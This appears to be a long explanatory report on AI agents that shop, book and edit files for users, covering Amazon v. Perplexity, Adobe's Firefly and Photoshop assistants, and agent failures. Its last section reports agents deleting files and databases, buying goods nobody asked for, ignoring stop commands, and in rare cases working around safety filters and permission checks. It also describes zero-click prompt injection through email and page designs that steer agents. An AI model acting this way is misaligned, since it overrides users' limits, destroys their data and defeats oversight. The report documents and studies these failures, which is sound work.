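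Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and tells users that they are responsible if it does. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini requires the user to press the buy button, but Parker (2025) wrote only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Chrome recognizes banking and medical sites by checking the address against a fixed list. Purchases are harder to recognize, because a button marked "Continue" may charge the card.

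Microsoft tells people to avoid using Browse with Copilot for credit card details, but it also suggests requests that begin with "Book". Users can follow both pieces of advice only if they enter the card details themselves.

### How often agents succeed on live sites

Live websites are hard to test on because their prices, stock and layouts keep changing. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 real websites, with people judging the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 56.3%, and several other agents only about 30%.

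Those results were far below the scores of around 90% that some developers had reported on WebVoyager, an older test. WebVoyager was too easy, because a simple agent that relied on Google searches could complete about half of its tasks. On the new test, Operator completed 83% of tasks that needed up to five steps but 43% of those that needed more than ten. Agents often ignored a site's filters or missed a condition about a number or date. In the hotel example, an agent might type "free cancellation" into the search box and then book a room that doesn't offer it.

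*ClawBench* (2026) came closer to testing the errands people would want to delegate, with 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, including purchases, appointments and job applications. Many of the tasks require the agent to take details from the user's documents and enter them correctly in long forms. The benchmark's software blocks only the final submission, so an agent can go through the whole checkout without buying anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks.

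The two tests used different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't mean that agents got worse. Both also used models that are now old. Agents have since improved a lot on long desktop tasks, so current ones probably do better on websites too. I still expect them to fail often enough that a person should read the booking before paying for it.

### Steering by page design

An assistant may choose a different product than its user would. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) had agents shop in a mock online store. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels to measure how much each factor affected the agents' choices.

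The agents generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, as a shopper would. But a product's position on the page also affected how often they bought it, and different models favored different positions. A "sponsored" label made a product less likely to sell, while an endorsement badge awarded by the store made it more likely. Agents may therefore resist some advertising, but stores can still influence their choices by endorsing products.

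Buttons and forms can mislead agents as well. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance. The designs steered agents to the bad outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, so better models may not solve this problem by themselves. Every task contained a dark pattern, but most web pages don't, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary tasks go wrong.

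Chrome's security design should keep some advertisements from the model, because it hides frames unrelated to the task, and many advertisements sit in frames, which are areas of a page that load from another company's address. But Parker noted that the first version was simpler than the full design. Hiding frames also wouldn't remove a sponsored hotel from the top of a travel site's own results, because it loads from the same address as the rest of the list.

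### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some stores would rather keep AI assistants off their websites. The main legal test concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon for a signed-in customer.

In October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising its Comet browser as ordinary Chrome. Amazon sued the next month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful. It also alleged that Comet put customers' data at risk and made shopping on Amazon worse.

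Amazon had a useful precedent. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a platform could shut out an outside company even when users had willingly given that company their passwords.

Perplexity argued that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions, according to Search Engine Journal. It also pointed out that its servers never contact Amazon's. Comet runs on the customer's computer and loads the page like any browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, which returns instructions. Perplexity compared this to Safari filling in an address at checkout. In a statement quoted by Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, it accused Amazon of protecting its advertising revenue,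 since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the ads.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reported. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

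On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person who enters a computer, and that the customer was the person entering Amazon's computers, while the assistant, however advanced, was a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers who use agents criminals. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that the ruling depended on how Comet works, and advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools use.

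The choice of browser therefore also matters legally. Copilot in Edge loads pages on the user's PC, much as Comet does. With Web Actions, the browser ran on Microsoft's servers and contacted the website from there. A court could still decide that the user was the one entering the site, but Microsoft would lack the argument that helped Perplexity most.

The ruling doesn't require any store to admit agents. The judges left open other kinds of claim and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked where this leaves users, since Amazon might have claims against them instead. He added that if every site can set legal barriers by contract, people may break rules they never read, but that site owners need some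 power to turn away unwanted visitors.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on September 21 that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The courts have not settled whether a store may use its terms to refuse a customer's agent.

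Amazon has begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and telling Muse users that unauthorized agents violate the store's conditions. Amazon compared such assistants to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

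I find Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves more convincing than its demand for a veto. A store has good reasons to know whether a person or a program is placing an order, such as investigating fraud. But an agent that identifies itself is much easier to block, so requiring identification could give the store a veto anyway.

Other retailers, including Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, have cooperated by helping Google develop the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases by agents. Google promises in *The new era of browsing* that Chrome will support it. A store that adopts the protocol can decide which functions to offer, as with any connector. An assistant that can buy only from participating stores may miss the cheapest one.

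## Editing images, video and PDFs in Adobe programs

An assistant that edits pictures depends more on the user's judgment than one that books hotels, because whether a set of product photos looks consistent is partly a matter of taste, while the dates on a booking are either right or wrong. The user therefore has to be able to see what the assistant changed.

Adobe has several assistants with similar names. Firefly AI Assistant runs on the Firefly website and uses tools from many Adobe programs. Photoshop, Premiere, Express and Acrobat each have their own assistant.

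### From a described result to a series of tools

Suppose a potter uploads six photos of mugs to Firefly AI Assistant and types, "Make these product photos consistent and resize them for three platforms." The potter needs square pictures for the online store, slightly tall ones for Instagram, and very tall ones for TikTok.

According to Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant overview*, the assistant breaks a request into steps and selects a tool for each. It can use more than 60 tools, including Auto Tone, Remove Background and Generative Fill, according to Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant now available in public beta*. Most of these were already in Adobe's programs before any assistant could call them. A call might specify a photo, a tool and a setting such as "exposure +0.6", and the software would return the edited photo for the model to examine.

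Adobe's closest published example is Adobe's *Build a brand with Firefly AI Assistant*, a tutorial about jewelry. The user uploads JPG or PNG files, asks for consistent studio lighting, confirms a plan or a choice of presets, checks the results and downloads them. Adobe's *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* gives the order for resizing. Put together, the mug job might go like this:

| Step | Likely tools | Result |
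|---|---|---|
| Examine the photos and propose a plan | The model itself | A plan for the potter to confirm |
| Match brightness and color | Presets, Auto Tone, exposure | 6 corrected photos |
| Tidy the backgrounds | Remove Background or blur | 6 photos with similar backdrops |
| Frame each photo for each platform | Crop or Generative Expand | 18 pictures |
| Reduce the file sizes | Resizing and compression | 18 smaller files |
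| Save | Creative Cloud, Adobe's online storage | 18 files to publish |

Correcting the color before cropping takes 6 corrections instead of 18 and keeps each mug the same color in all three versions. Shrinking the images comes last because it removes detail that a later step might need.

Automatic tone correction may not make the six mug photos consistent, because it typically adjusts each photo according to its own darkest and lightest areas. If one mug has a bright reflection on its glaze and the next doesn't, the same white tabletop can come out gray in the first photo and white in the second. Copying one photo's settings to the other five works only if the light was the same in all six. The assistant would do better to choose one photo as a reference and adjust the rest until the tabletop matches.

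The tutorial's sample request includes "Preserve the aesthetic and do not increase color saturation". This is a sensible precaution, because a customer who orders a mug that looks bright blue in the photo and receives a dull one may send it back.

Reframing a photo can also require the assistant to generate part of the picture. If each original is 6,000 pixels wide and 4,000 high, a full-height 9:16 crop for TikTok is only 2,250 pixels wide and would cut off the handle of a mug that takes up 2,600. To keep a strip 3,000 pixels wide, the picture has to be 5,333 pixels high, so Generative Expand has to create the missing 1,333 rows, a quarter of the finished picture. That hardly matters if the new part is plain wall, but it does if the tool adds a saucer that the potter doesn't sell.

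Adobe's assistant makes one pilot packaging mockup and waits for the user to select "Continue" before making the rest. The same approach would suit the mugs, because the potter could check one mug in all three sizes before the assistant made the other 15 pictures.

### Creative Skills

A Creative Skill is a workflow that Adobe has prepared for a common job. In the "social media assets" skill, the assistant crops around the subject or extends the picture, adapts it to each platform, reduces the file size and saves the results. According to Adobe, the Portrait Retouch workflow combines tools from Photoshop and Lightroom, Adobe's program for organizing and correcting photos, to adjust exposure, blur the background and crop, and it applies these changes to a whole set of pictures.

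Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ* explains that a user can start a skill by typing a command such as "/batch-edit-photos", or the assistant can start one itself when a request seems to match. Someone who wants only a small change can add "without using a skill" to the request. Otherwise, a request to brighten one portrait could also blur the background.

Skills make results more predictable, but only for the jobs Adobe has chosen. Adobe (2026) said in April that creators would be able to customize skills and create their own, but according to its FAQ, users still couldn't create them in November. A potter whose mugs always need the same gray backdrop can save that as a preference, or try Firefly Graph, a separate beta tool for building repeatable workflows.

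### Files, data and credits

Firefly AI Assistant works on files that the user uploads or keeps in Creative Cloud, so photos have to leave the user's computer for the assistant to edit them. Adobe promises not to train generative AI models on users' content, whichever model they choose.

Unless the user names a model, the assistant chooses between Adobe's own models and those of partner companies. Adobe describes the output of its Firefly models as safe for commercial use, but users have to decide for themselves whether a partner's model suits their project. The potter could publish a background made by a partner's model without having chosen it. Since November, users have been able to pick one model for a whole session.

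In September 2026, Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ* said the assistant stored only the preferences that users asked it to remember. By November it could add memories on its own during chats, and users could change or delete them in the settings. If it remembered that a user wanted warm light for an autumn campaign, it might make white mugs look cream in the next set of images.

Most AI edits use credits, which come with a subscription, and the number of credits varies by action. The FAQ shows an edited portrait that used five. At that rate, editing the 18 mug pictures would use 90. Adobe also warns that beta software can lose data, so the potter should keep the original photos somewhere else.

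### Photoshop and Express

Photoshop's assistant can make an edit or teach the user to make it. According to Digital Camera World's *You can now tell Photoshop’s AI Assistant what to do*, the assistant makes the change on a new layer if the user says "Do it for me" and explains the steps if the user says "Show me".

The desktop version of Photoshop's AI assistant, which entered beta in June 2026, can replace a background, rearrange a design to fit a poster or a social media post, and tidy a file by deleting empty layers and naming the others (Hook, 2026, *Photoshop Desktop AI Assistant (Early Beta)*). De Rosi writes in *Photoshop’s AI Assistant Is Coming to Desktop* that it runs online, works only in English and uses credits, and sees it as a way to speed up routine work while leaving precise edits to the photographer. Photoshop Elements, the simpler program for home users, has a more limited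 assistant that edits only the open image, so it can't process several images at once (Adobe, *AI Assistant (English-only Beta)*).

Hillary Grigonis, a wedding and portrait photographer, tested the web version in March 2026 for Digital Camera World's *I tried Photoshop’s new AI Assistant*. When she asked it to clean up some flyaway hair, it removed the entire person, and it did so again on a second attempt. When she asked it to make the eyes stand out, it brightened the whole face and brought out the redness of the skin. It also added a full moon to a landscape. Grigonis thought she could have finished several edits faster by hand.

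Grigonis tested an early beta on a few pictures, so her results don't give an error rate, and Adobe has had months to improve the assistant since. Two of the failures happened because the assistant chose the wrong area, an error that could, for example, brighten the cheeks instead of the eyes. She was more impressed by the instructions, which highlighted each tool on the screen when she pointed at its name.

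The designers of Express, Adobe's program for quickly making posters and social media posts, instead built an assistant that does tasks for the user. "We’re not a chatbot, we’re a do-bot," said George Goodman, the lead product manager. Adobe's *Behind the design* says the program's intended users didn't want to be shown how to do a task.

In an Adobe tutorial, an Express user turns on the assistant and selects "Make my photo look like a studio photo". The assistant can then remove distractions, improve the light and replace a cluttered background. This suits people who don't know photography terms such as "exposure", but they may be less likely to notice if the edit changes the color of a pot's glaze, for example.

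### Why layers make an edit easier to check

A flattened image, such as a JPEG, stores one color for each pixel and no record of earlier versions. A layered Photoshop file can keep the original picture at the bottom and each edit above it. An adjustment layer contains an instruction, such as "raise the brightness", and its mask determines where the instruction applies. For each pixel:

result = m × edited value + (1 − m) × original value

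The value of m is 1 where the mask is white, 0 where it is black, and between 0 and 1 where it is gray. If a pixel has a brightness of 120 and the full adjustment would raise it to 160, m = 0.5 gives 140. The user can hide the adjustment in the layered file to get 120 back, but a flattened file stores only the 140, so the user can't recover the original brightness from it.

The mask also shows where the assistant made its changes. If the assistant applied an effect meant for the eyes to the whole face, the mask will have a white patch the size of the face, which is easier to spot than a slight change in skin tone. The user can then paint the cheeks black on the mask to remove the effect there and keep it on the eyes.

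Generated pixels can also go on a separate layer, so the user can delete them. Unlike an exposure layer, though, a generated layer contains only a new picture, with no number the user can read and change. If a model redraws part of a mug to remove a shadow, it may make the handle slightly thinner, and no setting will show the change.

Taesiri and colleagues (2025), a group that included Adobe researchers, collected 83,000 requests from a Reddit forum where people ask volunteers to edit their photos. Human raters judged that the best AI editors could satisfy only about a third of the requests. The AI editors often altered people's faces or made touch-ups nobody had asked for. They did worse on precise edits, the kind a product photographer mostly needs, than on open-ended ones. The study tested general image models such as GPT-4o, not Adobe's assistants, and newer models are probably much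 better.

Photoshop users can check for such changes by placing the new version over the original and setting the top layer to "Difference", which turns every unchanged pixel black. Any shape still visible around the mug is something the model changed. In November 2026 Adobe also introduced Quick Compare, which shows an image before and after an edit, and Generative Restyle, which turns a typed edit request into adjustable sliders. The sliders make it easy to soften an effect but don't show whether a detail was in the original photo.

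Adobe says Firefly AI Assistant's final outputs "remain fully editable" because it works with Adobe's own file formats. This helps only if the user keeps those files, since the JPEGs posted to Instagram are flattened into a single layer. Even if a file is editable, the user may not be able to undo the assistant's changes, just as a flattened photo can be edited further but not turned back into the original.

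| Edit | What the user can inspect | How to reverse it later |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness on an adjustment layer | The setting and the mask | Hide or delete the layer |
| Background hidden with a mask | The edge of the mask | Change or remove the mask |
| Background extended on a new layer | The new pixels | Delete the layer |
| Whole photo regenerated and flattened | The new picture | Go back to a copy of the original |
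| Part of an interview cut in Premiere | The cut and the source footage | Restore the missing part |
| Words replaced in a PDF | The new wording | Go back to an earlier copy |

### Premiere

Video editing suits an assistant well because a bad cut in Premiere leaves the original footage intact. The project file stores a list of which parts of which clips to play, in what order and with what effects.

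According to Adobe, the assistant can sort and rename clips, find the questions in an interview, add markers and assemble a rough first version. In November 2026 Adobe added the ability to apply effects to every clip in a sequence and to track a masked subject through the frame.

These edits can be undone, but checking them takes time. Suppose an editor asks the assistant to blur a bystander's face, and the mask slips off for ten frames. At 25 frames a second, the face is visible for less than half a second, but anyone can pause the video and see it. To catch the error, the editor has to watch the whole shot, perhaps slowly.

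Omissions are a bigger problem. An interviewee might say, "It's safe, as long as you never leave it on overnight." A rough cut that stops after "safe" sounds natural. The missing words are still in the footage, but someone who watches only the three-minute cut of a two-hour interview won't know to look for them. For important quotations, the editor should play a few seconds of the source clip on either side of the cut.

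Some tasks don't change the project. In Illustrator, for example, the assistant can check a file for missing fonts or the wrong color mode before it goes to a printer.

### Acrobat

Acrobat's assistant originally answered questions about a PDF and linked to the passages it used. Since early 2026 it has also been able to make about a dozen kinds of edits on request, including deleting pages, text, images and comments, replacing words, and adding a password or an electronic signature.

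The assistant can also summarize a contract's terms or point out differences between versions, but in these cases it only informs the user. It doesn't negotiate a clause or decide whether the user should accept it. If a user asks whether a cancellation fee is normal, the assistant gives an answer, which may be wrong, and doesn't change the PDF.

Replacing words in a document can change more than the user intended. Suppose a user wants to give a customer more time to pay and asks the assistant to change "30 days" to "45 days" in a contract. The contract may also use "30 days" for the notice needed to cancel. If the assistant replaces both, the cancellation notice changes too, and the mistake is easy to miss because the page still looks professional.

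An ordinary PDF has no equivalent of an adjustment layer to show the old wording under the new. The user should name the clause in the request, save the result as a new file, and run Acrobat's Compare Files tool on the two versions. If the parties are still negotiating, Word with Track Changes is better for the edit because the other side can also see what changed.

More people may soon make such edits without opening Acrobat. EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (2026) reported that Adobe and Google plan to add Acrobat to the Adobe tools available in Gemini.

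### Work that repeats without a new request

In November 2026, Adobe (2026) previewed "always-on agents" for recurring work such as organizing new files, checking quality and preparing content for different channels. They keep working in the background when the user is away. With a single request, the potter could have the same correction and three crops applied to every new photo in a folder.

This would save a lot of dull work, but it would also repeat any mistake. If the potter buys a new lamp and the usual correction now turns white mugs yellow, six photos a day would produce 90 bad pictures in five days. That wastes some credits if the agent only saves the pictures, but if it also publishes them, customers may see them before the potter does.

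At the same event Adobe introduced Plan Mode, which lets the user review, edit and approve the agent's plan before it starts, or let the agent run without approval. Reviewing the plan is a useful check on a single job, but on a recurring job the agent may still be following in March a plan the potter approved in November, when the lamp and mugs were different. Looking at a few finished pictures each week would catch more problems than reviewing the plan once.

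Adobe also wants the assistant to act on other people's comments. Its April 2026 announcement said that clients and colleagues could review work in Frame.io, and the assistant would interpret their feedback and "automatically apply changes". Adobe's blog post said it would apply "the changes you want". Letting the user choose is a better design, because someone has to decide what to do when one client writes "warmer" and another writes "less orange".

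Adobe says that creative professionals "remain in control throughout the process". That is a fair description of the six mugs example if the potter looks at the plan and the pictures. It fits an always-on agent much less well, because the user is absent for most of the process. The user controls the standing instructions and can correct the results afterwards, which may be enough for cropping photos but isn't control throughout.

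### Agents from other companies

The local MCP connectors that Adobe previewed in November would let other companies' agents change a user's project files. Adobe says that the layers, vectors, bins and sequences would remain editable and that the user could step in at any time. EconoTimes reports that a private beta should start in early 2027.

Agents can already try to use Photoshop through screen control, but its buttons are small and crowded. ScreenSpot-Pro, a 2025 test of whether models can find the right place to click in professional programs, included Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. The best model when the test came out found 18.9% of the targets. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 86.3% for GPT-5.2 with the help of a coding tool. At that rate, an agent would still click the wrong place in about one step out of seven, and finding a button is only a small part of editing a photo.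 Connectors would avoid wrong clicks, but the agent could still edit the wrong part of the picture.

Plan Mode is a feature of Adobe's own agent, so whether an outside agent shows the user a plan first would depend on the company that made it. An outside agent might also make forty changes across a project before the user looked at it. Even if every layer were still editable, finding the one bad change would take a while. Saving a copy of the project first is an easy precaution.

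Axios' *Adobe brings agentic AI to Firefly, with Claude next* (2026) reported that Adobe was also building a lighter version of its assistant for chatbots, starting with Claude. Adobe says the full Firefly version is the one that offers "visibility into how your assets evolve at every step". People who use the tools from a chatbot may therefore see less of how their pictures were changed.

Guyot (2026) interviewed Ely Greenfield, Adobe's chief technology officer, about opening Adobe's programs to agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. The headline, *« Vous restez notre client »* ("You remain our customer"), suggests a commercial reason, that Adobe can still sell subscriptions when another company's agent does the editing. This doesn't settle who is responsible for the edit. Guyot noted that several questions remained open.

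### Artists' objections

Many artists distrusted Adobe's AI before it could edit anything by itself. In June 2024, Adobe introduced new terms of use that described its access to customers' content. The terms alarmed people who worked under confidentiality agreements or feared that Adobe would train AI on their art. Adobe said it had never trained Firefly on customers' content and rewrote the terms to rule out such training. The Firefly FAQ makes a similar promise.

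Adobe trained Firefly partly on pictures from Adobe Stock, its marketplace for licensed images. Some contributors objected that they had uploaded their work to sell it and had no way to keep it out of the training data. Adobe replied that its license allowed this, and it paid contributors a bonus. The bonus is some compensation, but accepting a license years before Firefly existed is weak evidence that an artist wanted to help train it.

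Newer objections concern control and quality. Devo (2026), in *Adobe MAX 2026 showed me the future of Photoshop, Premiere and Illustrator*, asked how opening the programs to outside agents would affect creative control and how anyone could trust the results. Grigonis compared Photoshop's assistant to an overenthusiastic intern and saw no reason for professional editors to worry about their careers yet.

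Adobe usually answers that the assistant does the tedious work and leaves people more time for their craft. It also reports that 78% of creators say creative AI has sped up the growth of their business or following. That figure, like the 75% from Adobe's earlier survey, covers creative AI in general, not just agents. The argument about tedious work is stronger, since few editors enjoy tasks like renaming 400 clips. But some people earn their living from batch retouching and resizing, and they may lose paid work.

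## How assistants go wrong: errors, overreach and hidden instructions

When an assistant sorts a folder, books a room or edits a picture badly, the cause is usually an error, overreach or prompt injection. An error means the assistant misread the task or the screen. Overreach means it did more than the user asked in order to finish the job. Prompt injection means it followed instructions that somebody planted in a file, an email or a web page.

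Any of these failures could spoil the receipts errand. An assistant that counts the duplicate restaurant bill and emails the accountant a total of $430 has made an error. If it gets the total right but attaches the user's bank statement as proof, it has overreached. If hidden text in one of the PDFs gets it to send the whole folder to a stranger, that is prompt injection. Checking the total before the email goes out would catch the error, but not the attached bank statement or the folder sent to a stranger.

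### One case of each

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, deleted about 48,000 files in less than two minutes and then apologized. The user had told it to change only a test copy of a project. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) traces the loss to a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored elsewhere look like an ordinary subfolder. This was an error, because the instruction was clear but the agent misjudged where the test copy ended and deleted the real project's files.

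*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case of overreach. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood, and it bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart, charging about $31 to his card. Operator could evidently use the store's website well enough to complete an order, but the journalist had only asked for information.

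Prompt injection also involves an attacker. In December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs, part of a security company, described three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called ReLeak. An attacker only had to email the victim hidden instructions. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the victim didn't have to open the email. The next time the victim asked Copilot for something, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material and leak private work data. Cato knew of no real attack that used the flaws.

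### What counts as overreach

Overreach is harder to define than error because it depends on what the user meant to allow. Wang and colleagues use the term "boundary violation" for cases where an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. They found violations in 261 of 695 incidents from two public databases. The databases mostly contain cases that made the news, so this 38% share can't be applied to all failures. In 170 of the 261 cases, the system did little on its own. In one of these, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

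*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as an assistant calling an airport without being asked, from data overreach, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Data overreach is easier to miss because nothing on the computer changes.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overreach as a problem of authorization rather than capability. An agent can complete its task and still do damage by taking a step that makes sense for the goal but that the user never approved. People rarely list everything that is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. This makes overreach hard to test, because if researchers write the limits into the request, they no longer test whether the agent can infer them from the situation.

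Small changes in the wording of a request can make an assistant overreach. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a leading agent that changed the remote login settings for a whole computer after it was given a slightly altered version of a harmless desktop task. The user hadn't authorized the change, and no attacker was involved.

### BLIND-ACT: pursuing a goal regardless

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave the name "blind goal-directedness" to an agent's tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, possible or sensible. The group, which included several Microsoft researchers, built a benchmark called BLIND-ACT to measure it. Its 90 tasks run on a Linux desktop with ordinary programs. Each task contains a trap, and there are 30 tasks for each of these kinds:

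- **Context:** The request is harmless, but the material isn't. For example, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the file also contains private notes.
- **Ambiguity:** The request leaves something out. A user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts, and the wrong one deletes all the files.
- **Contradiction or impossibility:** The request makes no sense as it stands. A user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

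The researchers tested nine models and gave each agent up to 15 steps per task. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then judged from the record of each run whether the agent had aimed for the undesirable result and whether it had achieved that result. The researchers labelled 48 runs by hand and agreed with about 94% of o4-mini's verdicts.

They also repeated the test with warnings in the agents' standing instructions. A short warning told the agent to consider factors such as safety, privacy and feasibility. A longer one also told it to pause and reflect before each step. The table compares the results with no warning and with the longer warning.

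| Model | Aimed at the bad result | Brought it about | Aimed at it, with warning | Brought it about, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 77.7% | 12.1% |
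| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% | 61.4% | 27.3% |

The short warning worked almost as well, with the rate of bad results averaging 30.0%. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so an assistant's maker should probably include one. But even with the longer warning, Claude Opus 4 still caused the bad result in about one task out of seven.

Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, aimed at the bad result in most tasks but usually failed because it was poor at using a computer. It therefore looks fairly safe when judged only by results. If its developers improved only its computer skills, it would do more harm.

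Some of the transcripts show that warnings have limited effect because an agent can identify a problem in its reasoning and still carry out the request. In the task about confidential files, o4-mini wrote that the requested setting was insecure, named a safer one, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to set aside 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk, wrote that this was unsafe and unrealistic but went ahead because the user had requested it.

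The 80.8% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers tried their tasks on several agents and kept only the tasks that reliably caused trouble. The judge was also too strict about contradictory and impossible requests. In that part of the hand check, the researchers agreed with seven of the ten flags it raised. And because every task contains a trap, the benchmark can't show whether the warnings would also make agents stop needlessly during normal work. The gaps between models, and between runs with and without a warning, are better evidence than the overall figure.

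### OS-Harm and OS-BLIND

BLIND-ACT took its judging approach from OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues. OS-Harm covers openly harmful requests, prompt injections, and misbehavior caused by a model's limited skill or flawed reasoning. It uses a language model as the judge because a fixed script can't cover every harmful thing an agent might do.

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, argue that such tests overlook requests that are entirely innocent. Their benchmark, OS-BLIND, consists of 300 tasks with such requests. In 159 of them, the danger is already on the computer or the web, such as a fake sign-in page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, it comes from what the agent does, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords to someone outside the company.

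Agents based on openly available models took the harmful action in more than 90% of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73%, and the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus in about 48%. The gap between the two Claude models was largest for pop-ups, where Sonnet took the harmful action in 94% of tasks and Opus in 44%. Most people would find these dangers easier to spot than a password buried in a document, but the agents did worse on them.

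When the researchers rewrote the requests to be openly malicious, the models recognized and refused far more of them. With innocent requests, the models mostly refused in the first few steps or not at all, even though the danger often appeared later. The results were worse in systems where one model divides the task and another carries out the pieces, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rising to 92.7%. A piece such as "attach this file" looks harmless without the rest of the task.

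Across six agents, harmful results were on average 3.8 times as common on OS-BLIND as on OS-Harm. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the average rate on OS-Harm was probably about a quarter or less. But OS-BLIND ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run went wrong, so the risk in a single run is lower than its reported rates.

### What newer models do

Most of the agents in these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model that Anthropic released in September 2026. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, but that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

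Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found that, in rare cases, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic says these actions served the user's task rather than any goal of the model's own, so they closely fit the definition of overreach.

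These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is normally a single output of the model, and a long desktop task can require 200 of them. If the cases were spread evenly, up to about 2% of such tasks would contain one, since 1 − 0.9999^200 is about 0.02.

OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office tests, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to lose data, make unauthorized transactions or take more access than it should. OpenAI and Anthropic are both assessing their own products, but Anthropic's account is somewhat more convincing because it includes unfavorable results.

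### Lost files

On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his syllabus for the term and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Cross reports that Baude recovered them from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's apology for "my own carelessness". Such an apology is poor evidence of what went wrong, because the model may simply generate a plausible explanation, and a log of the commands would be much more useful.

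Most of the other cases below come from the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected.

| Assistant | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Coding agent | Deleted a company's live database after its founder had ordered a freeze on changes |
| Google Antigravity | Coding agent | Deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, and recovery largely failed |
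| Cursor | Coding agent | Deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Coding agent | Deleted about 48,000 project files |
| Claude Cowork | General assistant, installed separately | Removed a folder with about 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop |
| OpenClaw | Personal agent, installed separately | Began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and continued after repeated commands to stop |
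| Claude, November 2026 | General assistant, separate from Windows | Deleted a professor's syllabus and lecture notes |

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a less certain case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

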